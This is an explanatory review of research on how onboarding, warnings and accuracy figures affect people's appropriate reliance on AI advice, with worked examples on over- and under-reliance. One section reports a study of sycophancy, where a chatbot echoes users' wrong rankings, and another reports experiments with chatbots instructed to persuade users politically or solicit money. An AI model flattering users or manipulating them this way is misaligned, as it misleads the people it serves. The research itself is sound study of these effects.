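# Onboarding users to AI decision support: what training and introductory material do to appropriate reliance

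## What onboarding is and how appropriate reliance is measured

In research on AI advisers, onboarding is the information, instruction or practice that people get before they start working with an AI system. For example, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars before. Each participant read an introduction, completed a guided tutorial on the interface and answered a few questions to show that they had understood the task. They then judged whether the asking prices in used-car listings were "Reasonable" or "Overpriced". Each listing showed photographs, mileage, registration year and the asking price, along with an AI system's choice between the same two labels (the system was OpenAI's GPT-5.1). The AI was right about three listings in four, so participants who wanted to do well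 had to follow it most of the time and still catch some of its mistakes.

In AI decision support, a system gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision, as when doctors read scans with an AI's help. Users' reliance on the system is what they do with its advice. Reliance is appropriate when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Researchers who study onboarding test whether anything users read, hear or practise beforehand brings them closer to appropriate reliance.

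### Four kinds of onboarding

General lessons aim to teach AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they do badly and how to use them. An example would be a short text warning that language models can state falsehoods fluently. Such lessons apply to any AI system, so they contain nothing specific to the one the user works with. Onboarding can add facts about that system, such as how often it is right, what data it learned from and which cases its developers know it gets wrong.

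In practice on chosen examples, users work through cases instead of reading a description. The trainer picks cases that reveal an error region, a recognisable kind of case in which the AI is often wrong. For a system that judges customer reviews, sarcastic reviews might be one. How to pick the cases is a research problem of its own. The remaining kind, exposure to errors, lets users see the AI's mistakes, or their own, before anything depends on the result. It is meant to make users question their assumption that the AI, or their own judgment, is dependable, though it may not teach them any pattern in the errors.

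Real onboarding combines a description of the system with practice. In their experiment on fake hotel reviews in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) gave participants a general idea of the AI but didn't tell them its accuracy. Participants then completed two practice reviews with feedback before the first review that counted.

Feedback during use is separate from onboarding, even when the content is the same. Its main form is outcome feedback, which tells users after a decision whether they and the AI were right, and can continue for as long as they use the system. Explanations or confidence scores shown with each piece of advice are also part of use. The distinction is sometimes hard to draw. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which lay people judged 40 offender profiles and predicted who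 would be rearrested. Participants learned the true outcome for the first 14 profiles, and the AI's predictions appeared only after that. Those 14 profiles count as onboarding because participants had not yet started working with the AI.

### Four outcomes

When advice is either right or wrong and the user either accepts or rejects it, a single case can end in four ways.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
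|---|---|---|
| AI's advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI's advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of its correct advice that they reject. The choice of denominator makes a large difference. In the simplest version of the car experiment, people accepted wrong advice in 14.1% of all trials, but the AI was wrong in only a quarter of the trials, so they accepted about 56% of the wrong advice they received.

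One well-known source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. A user can also over-rely without automation bias, by checking carefully and still accepting wrong advice.

The grid also requires a known right answer and advice that is wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis, that generative AI often meets neither condition, because a long answer can be partly right. They also discuss an objection to grading by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI when in doubt is sensible, but the grid scores it as over-reliance on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. An alternative is to grade the user's strategy, by whether they followed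 the AI in cases where it could be expected to do better than they would. That seems fair to the user, but it requires a good estimate of how well the user and the AI are likely to do in each kind of case. Passi and colleagues note that most studies grade outcomes.

### Why the user's first answer matters

Acceptance rates don't show whether the advice changed the user's answer. A user who accepts 90% of the right advice may have weighed it and been convinced, or she may have already reached the same answers on her own. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have the user answer alone, then show her the advice and let her revise. In a yes/no task this yields eight combinations, because the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. They exclude the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, arguing that nobody can observe in those cases whether the user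 relied on the AI or on herself, and calculate two ratios from the other four.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. A user who scored 1 on both would judge advice perfectly, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as theoretical.

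Researchers define these terms differently, so two percentages with nearly the same name can measure quite different things. Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" only when a user abandons a right answer because of wrong advice, whereas the wider sense in the table includes every acceptance of wrong advice. They also count only changes of mind as correct AI reliance, while Passi and colleagues count every agreement with right advice.

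In the hotel-review experiment, 199 people each judged whether 16 reviews were genuine or fake. Their advice came from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. It was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People who saw only the advice scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance and 71.9% on relative self-reliance, which means they mostly kept their original answers. When the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance barely changed (69.5%). Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance to change answers when they pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When people's own answers conflicted with the AI's, they accepted 34% of its correct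 advice and rejected 80% of its wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the two-step procedure can itself lower over-reliance, because people who have just committed to an answer may cling to it. They suspect that it depressed relative AI reliance in their own data. Many workplaces would not want the procedure either, but it has become the norm in experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and in 20 of them participants answered before they saw the advice. The studies varied more in their analysis. Ten used Schemmer's two ratios or close relatives, ten used plain over- and under-reliance, and two classified the AI's influence on the user as harmful or beneficial. Results with the same label may therefore rest on different formulas, which need to be checked before the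 results are compared. Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, so these measures have so far mostly been applied to people with no professional stake in the task.

### Why trust questionnaires are no substitute

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help, while reliance is an act, and people can have one without the other. A client may distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one particular recommendation. Asking people how much they trust a system would be much easier than measuring reliance, but their answers may not show whether they rely on it.

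The hotel-review experiment has evidence on this. After the last review, participants rated four statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45 without highlighted words and 4.40 with them, practically identical, although the second group had changed its mind in favour of right advice more often. The questionnaire alone would have missed that change in behaviour. Differences between individuals tell against it as well. People with higher trust scores had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, which means that they accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. (The ratings came at the end, so trust may partly have followed from behaviour; as an argument against using them as a measure this makes no difference.)

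A trust score therefore mostly tracks how much advice a person takes. If a training course lowers trust, its users may have become better at spotting errors or simply suspicious of everything. Raees and Papangelis conclude much the same about subjective ratings in general, noting that people can express high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

### Discrimination against a general shift

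Two quite different changes can bring over-reliance down. The user may get better at telling right advice from wrong advice, which is discrimination. Or the user may accept less advice of every kind, a general shift in reliance with no gain in discrimination. To separate them, researchers borrow signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception for observers who must decide whether a faint signal is present. In the version that Berger and colleagues apply to advice, the hit rate H is the share of right advice that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, sets out for a different purpose, are:

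d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. The first quantity, d-prime, measures discrimination between right and wrong advice, and is zero when a user accepts both equally often. The second, the criterion c, measures the user's general leaning, and is negative for a user inclined to accept advice and positive for one inclined to reject it.

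The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An AI advises on 100 yes/no cases and is right in 80. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice always decides correctly. An untrained user accepts 90% of the right advice (72 correct decisions) and 60% of the wrong advice. Rejecting the other 8 pieces of wrong advice brings the total to 80 correct decisions. One group of such users then gets a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and another gets a lesson on where this particular AI fails.

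| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions out of 100 | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any onboarding | 90% | 60% | 80 | 1.03 |
| After a general warning | 75% | 35% | 73 | 1.06 |
| After a lesson on where the AI fails | 90% | 30% | 86 | 1.81 |

The warning reduces over-reliance from 60% to 35%, but users make seven more mistakes than before because they catch five more errors and reject twelve more pieces of good advice. Reporting only over-reliance would therefore make the warning look like a success. Users' d-prime stays near 1.0, which means they are no better at judging advice, while c moves from −0.77 to −0.14, which means they are much less willing to take it. The lesson reduces over-reliance by about as much without making users reject more good advice.

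Whether a general shift does harm depends on the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a one-point drop in how often people follow right advice loses four times as many correct decisions as a one-point drop in how often they follow wrong advice gains. If the AI were right in only 50 cases, the same warning would raise correct decisions from 65 to 70. The warning reduces correct decisions when the AI's accuracy is above 62.5% and increases them when it is below, even if it affects the people who read it in exactly the same way.

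When d-prime is calculated over all cases, it mixes skill at the task with skill at judging advice. Someone who never looks at the advice and gets 70% of cases right, whether or not the AI does, will agree with the AI in 70% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. That gives a d-prime of 1.05, as high as that of the untrained user in the table. Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only cases in which the user's first answer conflicts with the AI's. In their pooled results for those cases, users accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a d-prime of only about 0.4, a figure that can't be compared with a d-prime calculated over all cases.

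### The distinction in the used-car experiment

The car-price experiment shows a general shift in actual behaviour. It varied the display during use rather than the onboarding, so it is evidence only about how to read reliance data. The AI was multi-modal, meaning that it combined different types of input, in this case photographs and technical specifications. Mishra and colleagues split their participants into four groups of 60, and each person judged 16 listings. The first group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The second also saw the separate verdicts that the AI reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The third saw the overall verdict with a short written explanation, and the fourth saw all of this information.

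Participants made more correct decisions as they were shown more, from 61.8% with only the AI's verdict to 66.9% with the full display. However, they accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured as d-prime, was very low in both conditions, at roughly 0.3 and 0.4. Most of the change was in the criterion, their general willingness to accept advice. Mishra and colleagues describe this pattern by plotting how often each group accepted right advice against how often it overrode wrong advice. A uniform rise in acceptance would produce a line with a slope of −1.00, and the observed slope was −0.88.

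Accuracy rose because the AI was right more often than its users. All four groups would have been even more accurate, at 75%, if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

When the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, showing them separately raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. This is odd because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right in exactly 75% of cases whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate that the advice was more likely to be correct.

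Discrimination may have improved modestly without the study detecting it. Only a quarter of the listings carried wrong advice, about four per person, and the groups did not differ detectably on those trials (p = 0.218). Still, the data show no sign of an improvement large enough to be useful.

### What onboarding has to achieve

Onboarding has to get users through four steps to move them from the first row of the worked example to the last, and the benefit is lost if any one of them fails.

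The user has to know the error region, which presupposes that there is one. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If all of an AI's errors were random, users would do best to accept everything from a system that is better than they are on average and nothing from one that is worse, and training could not improve on this policy.

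Then the user has to recognise the region in a live case. A rule such as "the AI misjudges cars with unusual equipment" is little help to someone who cannot tell which equipment is unusual. People may also rely on a cue of their own that is unrelated to errors, as the car buyers did when they took agreement between two verdicts as confirmation.

The user must also make the effort to check the AI's advice. Passi and colleagues describe how users of generative AI judge accuracy by fluency, length and speed when verification is laborious. In work that Raees and Papangelis review, people were less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake had high stakes, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when the stakes were low, such as in rating the mood of a tweet. A user can pass a quiz on the AI's weaknesses and still accept its advice unchecked when busy, so a knowledge test at the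 end of training is a poor measure of whether users will check.

Finally, the user has to be able to do better than the AI when checking its advice, and not every user can. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, also on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so taking more of its advice would have made them more accurate. Even inside an error region, the AI may still be more accurate than the user. Suppose it is wrong there in 40 cases out of 100, twice its overall rate in the worked example. In a yes/no task, a user who has learned the region perfectly and rejects all advice in it will be right in 40 of those cases, while a user who accepts all of it will be right in 60. For someone who would otherwise accept everything, the lesson helps only if their own judgement is right in more than 60% of those cases.

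## General lessons about AI's limits: texts, videos and workshops

General lessons aren't about any one system, so they can't identify a particular system's error regions. They could improve appropriate reliance only by making people check advice more carefully or by giving them a rough idea of where mistakes are likely. Few experiments have tested whether this happens, and only some measured both over-reliance and under-reliance.

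### A short text for school-leavers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave a text about ChatGPT to students in their last year of school in Estonia. They randomly assigned students to read either the full text or only its opening, which described ChatGPT and its strengths. Their analysis covers 36 students, 19 who read the full text and 17 who read only the opening. The full text also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts and showed screenshots of real mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the opening.

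Everyone then worked through eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The researchers had picked the puzzles so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

Students who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, and those who read the short one accepted 55.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But under-reliance was much higher among readers of the full text, who rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% among readers of the short one (p = 0.025).

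Thirty-six students are too few to support the paper's title. Each student saw only four wrong answers, so an individual's over-reliance could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and students differed widely. The means and standard deviations in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The lesson may have halved over-reliance or made it worse. With groups of this size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 28 points or more. Detecting a real fall of 7 points equally reliably would take about 260 students in each group. (The p-value that Puppart and Aru give for over-reliance, 0.236, appears to come from a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction only. A two-tailed test, the kind they seem to have used for under-reliance, would give about 0.47.)

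The rise in under-reliance is also less certain than its p-value suggests, with a confidence interval of 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the full text in under 30 seconds but applied no equivalent rule to the short text, so only the trained group lost its hastiest readers. Students who took longer over their decisions tended to reject more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Removing hasty students may therefore have raised the trained group's rejection rates even if the lesson had no effect.

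### Better judgement or general caution

Readers of the full text accepted less of both the correct and the incorrect advice, which suggests a general shift in reliance. Puppart and Aru thought this explanation a poor fit because a general aversion to ChatGPT should have lowered over-reliance as well. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and the interval around that figure easily includes a fall of 18 points, which would match the size of the change in under-reliance. The results are therefore compatible with either a uniform drop in acceptance or one confined to correct advice. Nothing in the figures suggests that the full text made readers better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Calculated from the group averages, d-prime was about 0.7 with the short text and 0.4 with the full one.

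The text was likely to make students cautious. They read that ChatGPT sometimes fails at even simple problems in mathematics and logic, and that its mistakes are unpredictable. The first warning was true, but it applied equally to all eight puzzles, including the four that ChatGPT had solved. Neither warning helps anyone decide which of two confident solutions is wrong. One tip was to ask the same question several times in different words, but the students couldn't do this because they had only a fixed screenshot.

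The students were also poor at checking the answers themselves. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right one in only 22 of those cases (32%), when guessing among the four options would have produced 25%. About half of the students accepted a solution in which an object weighed minus 200 grams. Those given the full text showed no sign of being more careful, since decisions took a similar time in the two groups (1.56 and 1.64 minutes).

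A test in which half the advice is wrong favors cautious users, but only 57.2% of decisions to accept or reject advice were appropriate with the full text, compared with 62.5% with the short one. If the AI were right 90% of the time and students accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in this test, the figures would be about 62% and 77%.

Users who get a general warning learn that the AI makes errors, but not where. Those who can check the advice may do so. Those who can't, or don't, can act on the warning only by accepting less advice, and they will then reject good advice along with the bad. *Striking the balance between fake and real* (2023), a paper on misinformation, starts from the similar problem that warnings about false information can also make people suspicious of accurate information.

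### Earlier texts and warnings

Two earlier studies had more encouraging results. *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (Morrill and Noetel, 2023) tested a five-minute text, and *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) tested a short warning that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. According to Puppart and Aru, the text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and the warning significantly reduced over-reliance. They give no effect sizes for either study and don't mention whether the warning also made people reject correct advice. Chiang and Yin later tested lessons in machine learning instead of warnings in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

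Oddly, two texts of nearly the same length had opposite effects on under-reliance. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT. They also list Morrill and Noetel's experiment among those with university students, who may be better at checking answers than school pupils. The later study had only 36 students, so the difference could also be due to chance.

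Unlike both texts, Chiang and Yin's warning describes a condition under which advice gets worse. A user who recognises unfamiliar cases can be careful with those and keep accepting advice about the rest. The warning may be harder to apply to a language model, because users seldom know what its training data contained.

### Instructions and reminders to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an intervention that was little more than a general call for caution. They ran four small experiments, with 61 people in the laboratory and 70 online. Participants classified abstract figures by rules they didn't know, or judged whether pictures were real or fake. Participants worked alone in the first session, then received advice in the second that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up the advice, and they lowered its quality for part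 of the session. Before the second session, one group read an instruction to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, while the other read neutral information.

Peters and Scharlau expected the sceptical group to cope better with bad advice, but the instruction made performance worse. Reported trust and distrust did not differ between the groups. Trust rose in both groups after the advice got worse, so the ratings don't show that participants noticed the change. This is the most direct evidence that telling people to be careful can do harm, although participants in these experiments could check the advice only by looking at the image again.

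A one-sentence reminder did better in another experiment, though on only one of its two tasks. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 crowd workers in the United States. Participants answered two logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans two jars held. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. The reminder appeared during use, so it isn't onboarding, but it condenses a general lesson into one sentence.

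Half of the LSAT advice was wrong. Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. Over-reliance was 44% with the disclaimer and 56% without it (p = 0.05), while under-reliance was 29% and 34% (p = 0.2). Their combined measure, the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the acceptance rate for wrong advice, was 1.62 with the disclaimer and 1.17 without it (p = 0.04), so people with the disclaimer distinguished right advice from wrong advice better. Puppart and Aru cite this as a reduction in both kinds of error, which overstates the result because the fall in under-reliance was not significant.

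The jar task gave a different result from the LSAT. When Bo and colleagues defined reliance as moving almost all the way to the AI's number, people with the disclaimer followed bad advice less often (21% against 32%, p = 0.02). They also seemed to follow good advice less often (39% against 47%, p = 0.2), which looks more like a general shift away from the AI's advice. The LSAT gain rests on two questions per person and was one of 36 comparisons with the control group, so it needs repeating. It also didn't produce significantly more correct final answers. Bo and colleagues expect people to come to ignore a fixed reminder, and suggest that it may work best for new users or short interactions.

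### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a much longer lesson, a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be incomplete or wrong. Then, in small groups, they worked through exercises that each gave them a goal and a draft prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it and judged the result. If the answer fell short, they revised the prompt or continued the conversation. None of the exercises resembled the science problems in the later test.

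That test came two days later. Seventy-six pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and pupils could use it or write their own. They did not know that three of the six suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

Pupils who took the workshop used 51.5% of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They used the good prompts nearly as often as the other group (74.4% and 79.2%, no reliable difference). After using a deficient prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also matched the quality of the prompt more closely. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 in the other group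 (p = 0.040).

None of these outcomes measures over-reliance or under-reliance. A prompt is a question to the AI, so rejecting a poor one is a different skill from rejecting poor advice. Clerc and colleagues don't report how often pupils adopted right and wrong answers from the chatbot. Even for prompts, the evidence of better discrimination is weak. The d-prime for telling good prompts from deficient ones was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the other, a non-significant difference (p = 0.150). The workshop pupils used fewer suggested prompts overall, so general caution may account for part of the result.

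One finding does suggest that the practice taught them more than caution. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers were worse than when they kept it. This was not true of workshop pupils, who may have learned to write a workable replacement, making it much less harmful to reject a good prompt unnecessarily.

The school's timetable, not random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, and Clerc and colleagues had no measure of pupils' earlier ability in science. Another 27 pupils, more than a fifth of those who attended the workshop, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If they were weaker or less keen than their classmates, the results overstate the workshop's effect. The other group had no alternative lesson, so two hours of extra attention could also have contributed to the results.

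### Lessons on how and what to ask

Lessons can also try to improve the advice itself by teaching people to ask better questions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* to counter sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items for imaginary survival situations alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version.

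After two such tasks, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with general tips on prompting. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. Both groups then did two more tasks. Because everyone received some training, the experiment can show how the specific lesson compares with the general one, but not how either compares with no training.

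After the specific lesson, the AI was less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same rank (odds ratio 0.26). But the lesson did not reduce the share of users' wrong items that reappeared somewhere in the AI's recommendations (p = 0.712), and final rankings were no more accurate. Over- and under-reliance don't apply directly here, because a ranking can be partly right.

Another approach is to teach people which questions not to ask AI. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (2025) reports a randomised trial of health lessons with Australian adults who had no university education. (It says 592 people were analysed, but its group sizes add up to 599.) Participants saw a short animation, a set of images or neither, then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions on a five-point scale. For higher-risk questions,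 which would usually need clinical interpretation, ratings averaged 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 without a lesson. Ratings for lower-risk questions did not change.

Such caution is selective, unlike the caution a general warning tends to produce. But the trial measured intentions and gave participants no advice to judge, so it can't show whether they would have acted on those intentions or how they would have judged an answer. Participants also reported less trust in ChatGPT, which could also affect how they treat its answers to low-risk questions.

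### Why resisting persuasion is a different skill

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a short warning protects people from an AI that tries to influence them. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments, a total of 3,208 Americans discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their view. Some first read a few sentences warning that language models can present information selectively and may be instructed to persuade. The warning cut attitude change by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale, and did not significantly lower trust in generative AI. In the second experiment, also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

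In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a role-playing lesson of about 15 minutes in which participants acted as a language model in training. They chose likely next words and preferred answers, and watched a score change in response. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then used one of three chatbots: one that asked for charity donations, one that asked for money for no particular cause, or one that recommended hotels. The role-play group had 42% lower odds than the control group of giving the money or choosing the promoted hotel (p = 0.045). The odds were lower in both honest and malicious situations, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson seems to build "a general resistance".

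In such experiments, someone who never changes their mind gets a perfect score for resistance. In AI decision support, the same person would reject all advice, which means no over-reliance but 100% under-reliance. Political questions also rarely have a right answer, so researchers can't sort changes of mind into appropriate and inappropriate ones. Discounting everything a chatbot produces makes sense when it has instructions to argue one side, but when an adviser is right four times in five, users have to identify the one time it is wrong. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

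### Length, practice or specificity

The table leaves out the persuasion studies because they had no right and wrong advice to count. Where it gives two percentages, the first is for people who had the lesson or disclaimer. The entries for Morrill and Noetel and for *You'd Better Stop!* come from Puppart and Aru's summary, and a dash marks anything that summary leaves out.

| Study | Length | Practice | Share of advice that was wrong | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
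|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 4.3 minutes | None | 50% | 48.7% against 55.9%, not significant | 36.8% against 19.1% |
| Morrill and Noetel | 5 minutes | None | – | Fell | Fell |
| *You’d Better Stop!* | Short text | None | – | Fell | – |
| Peters and Scharlau | One instruction | None | Rose during the session | Overall performance fell | Overall performance fell |
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT questions | One sentence with each piece of advice | None | 50% | 44% against 56% | 29% against 34%, not significant |
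| Bo and colleagues, jars, strictest definition | One sentence with each piece of advice | None | Depended on the user's first estimate | 21% against 32% | 61% against 53%, not significant |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Yes | Not fixed | Not measured | Not measured |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two videos | None | Rankings could be partly right | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* | Brief animation or images | None | No advice | Not measured | Not measured |

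The length of the training doesn't explain the pattern. Two texts of four to five minutes had opposite effects on under-reliance, and a single sentence helped people tell right advice from wrong on the LSAT questions. The outcomes of the two-hour lesson are the hardest to compare with the rest. Of these studies, only the trials of doctors trained in AI literacy report how much right and wrong advice participants accepted after hours of teaching.

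The evidence for practice comes mainly from Clerc and colleagues' workshop, the only lesson in the table that included any. But the workshop was also by far the longest lesson, and no comparison group received two hours of explanation without exercises. Its benefits could come from the practice, the length, the content or differences between classes. Fan and colleagues' role-play was also interactive, yet people who did it still resisted honest and malicious requests alike, so interactivity alone may not teach people to tell the two apart.

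Specific lessons look more promising, though most of the evidence for them is indirect. Chiang and Yin's warning named a condition under which advice gets worse, and it reduced over-reliance. The health lessons lowered intentions for risky questions only. Puppart and Aru's text named a weakness, but it applied to every puzzle in the test, so the text was no more useful than a general warning. Naming a weakness can help only if it applies to some of the user's cases and not others.

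The two direct comparisons of specific and general lessons provide limited support for specific ones. Koyuturk and colleagues' specific lesson reduced one form of copying more than general tips did, but it did not lead to higher final accuracy. Orchinik and Rand found no difference between the effects of their general and specific warnings, although the specific warning added information about the chatbot's aim, not about the kinds of case in which it makes mistakes.

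Questionnaires on AI literacy can't replace tests of how people use AI. The role-playing lesson raised people's literacy scores, but the scores did not predict who gave in to the chatbot. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes were unrelated to their final marks. Some surveys find a correlation between AI literacy and reliance, but people who know more about AI also tend to differ in other ways that could explain it.

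A direct test would give people general or specific lessons of equal length, with or without practice, and then have everyone work through the same cases. If people varied as much as the Estonian students did, detecting a seven-point difference in over-reliance between any two of the lessons would take about 520 participants.

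## Facts about the particular system: accuracy figures, known failures and framing

The simplest fact an introduction can give about a particular system is its accuracy. Microsoft's design guideline *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* advises designers to help users understand how often an AI may make mistakes. Researchers can easily test the effect of an accuracy figure by changing the number and keeping everything else the same.

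### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with crowd workers. Participants read about people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. They then saw a machine-learning model's yes/no prediction and could change their own.

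The first experiment had 1,994 participants, who each judged 40 cases. Some read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of speed daters, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same cases, so only the stated accuracy differed. This figure also appeared beside every prediction, so it was more than an introduction. After 20 cases, a feedback screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

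Before they saw the feedback screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. A figure of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure at all. The differences were modest. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) puts agreement with the model at about 75% of final decisions with a low figure or none, and 80% with a high one. In cases where people had first disagreed with the model, the stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer before the feedback screen, and 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

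The other two experiments varied how accurate the model was on the cases that people saw. In the second, 757 people read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and it then got either 55% or 100% of the cases right. After feedback, the stated figure still affected people who had seen the model get every case right, but it had no detectable effect on those who had seen it get 55% right. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated figures of 50% and 90%. Both the stated figure and the observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model in the second half, and the stated figure did so even among people who had seen the model get only 55% right. Yin and colleagues suspect that the stated figure mattered here because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

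In the first experiment, people who had read that the model was 95% accurate surprisingly agreed with it slightly more often after learning that it had got only 80% of the first 20 cases right. The explanation that best fits the data is that people compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model on those cases, so nearly everyone learned from the feedback screen that it was better at the task than they were. Those who had read 90% also had little reason to discard that figure, since a model that is 90% accurate will make four or more mistakes in 20 cases about 13% of the time.

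Yin and colleagues counted how often people followed the model but didn't separate its right predictions from its wrong ones, so their results can't show whether a stated accuracy figure affects how well people tell the two apart. An effect would be surprising, because the figure was the same for every case. A high figure probably made people accept more predictions of both kinds. As in the used-car experiment, that alone could have made them more accurate, because the model outperformed almost all of them.

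### Why an average can't identify the wrong cases

In this hypothetical example, two systems each advise a bank on 100 yes/no loan decisions, and both are 80% accurate. System A does badly with self-employed applicants and System B with applicants under 25. (For simplicity, no applicant is both.)

| | Self-employed (20 applicants) | Under 25 (20 applicants) | Everyone else (60 applicants) | Right in total |
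|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6 right | 17 right | 57 right | 80 |
| System B | 17 right | 6 right | 57 right | 80 |

An introduction that gives only average accuracy would be the same for both systems. A loan officer who accepts all the advice makes 80 correct decisions with either one. If she instead rejects only the advice about self-employed applicants, she makes 88 correct decisions with System A and 66 with System B. To decide whether to use that rule, she needs to know where the system makes its errors, which the average doesn't show.

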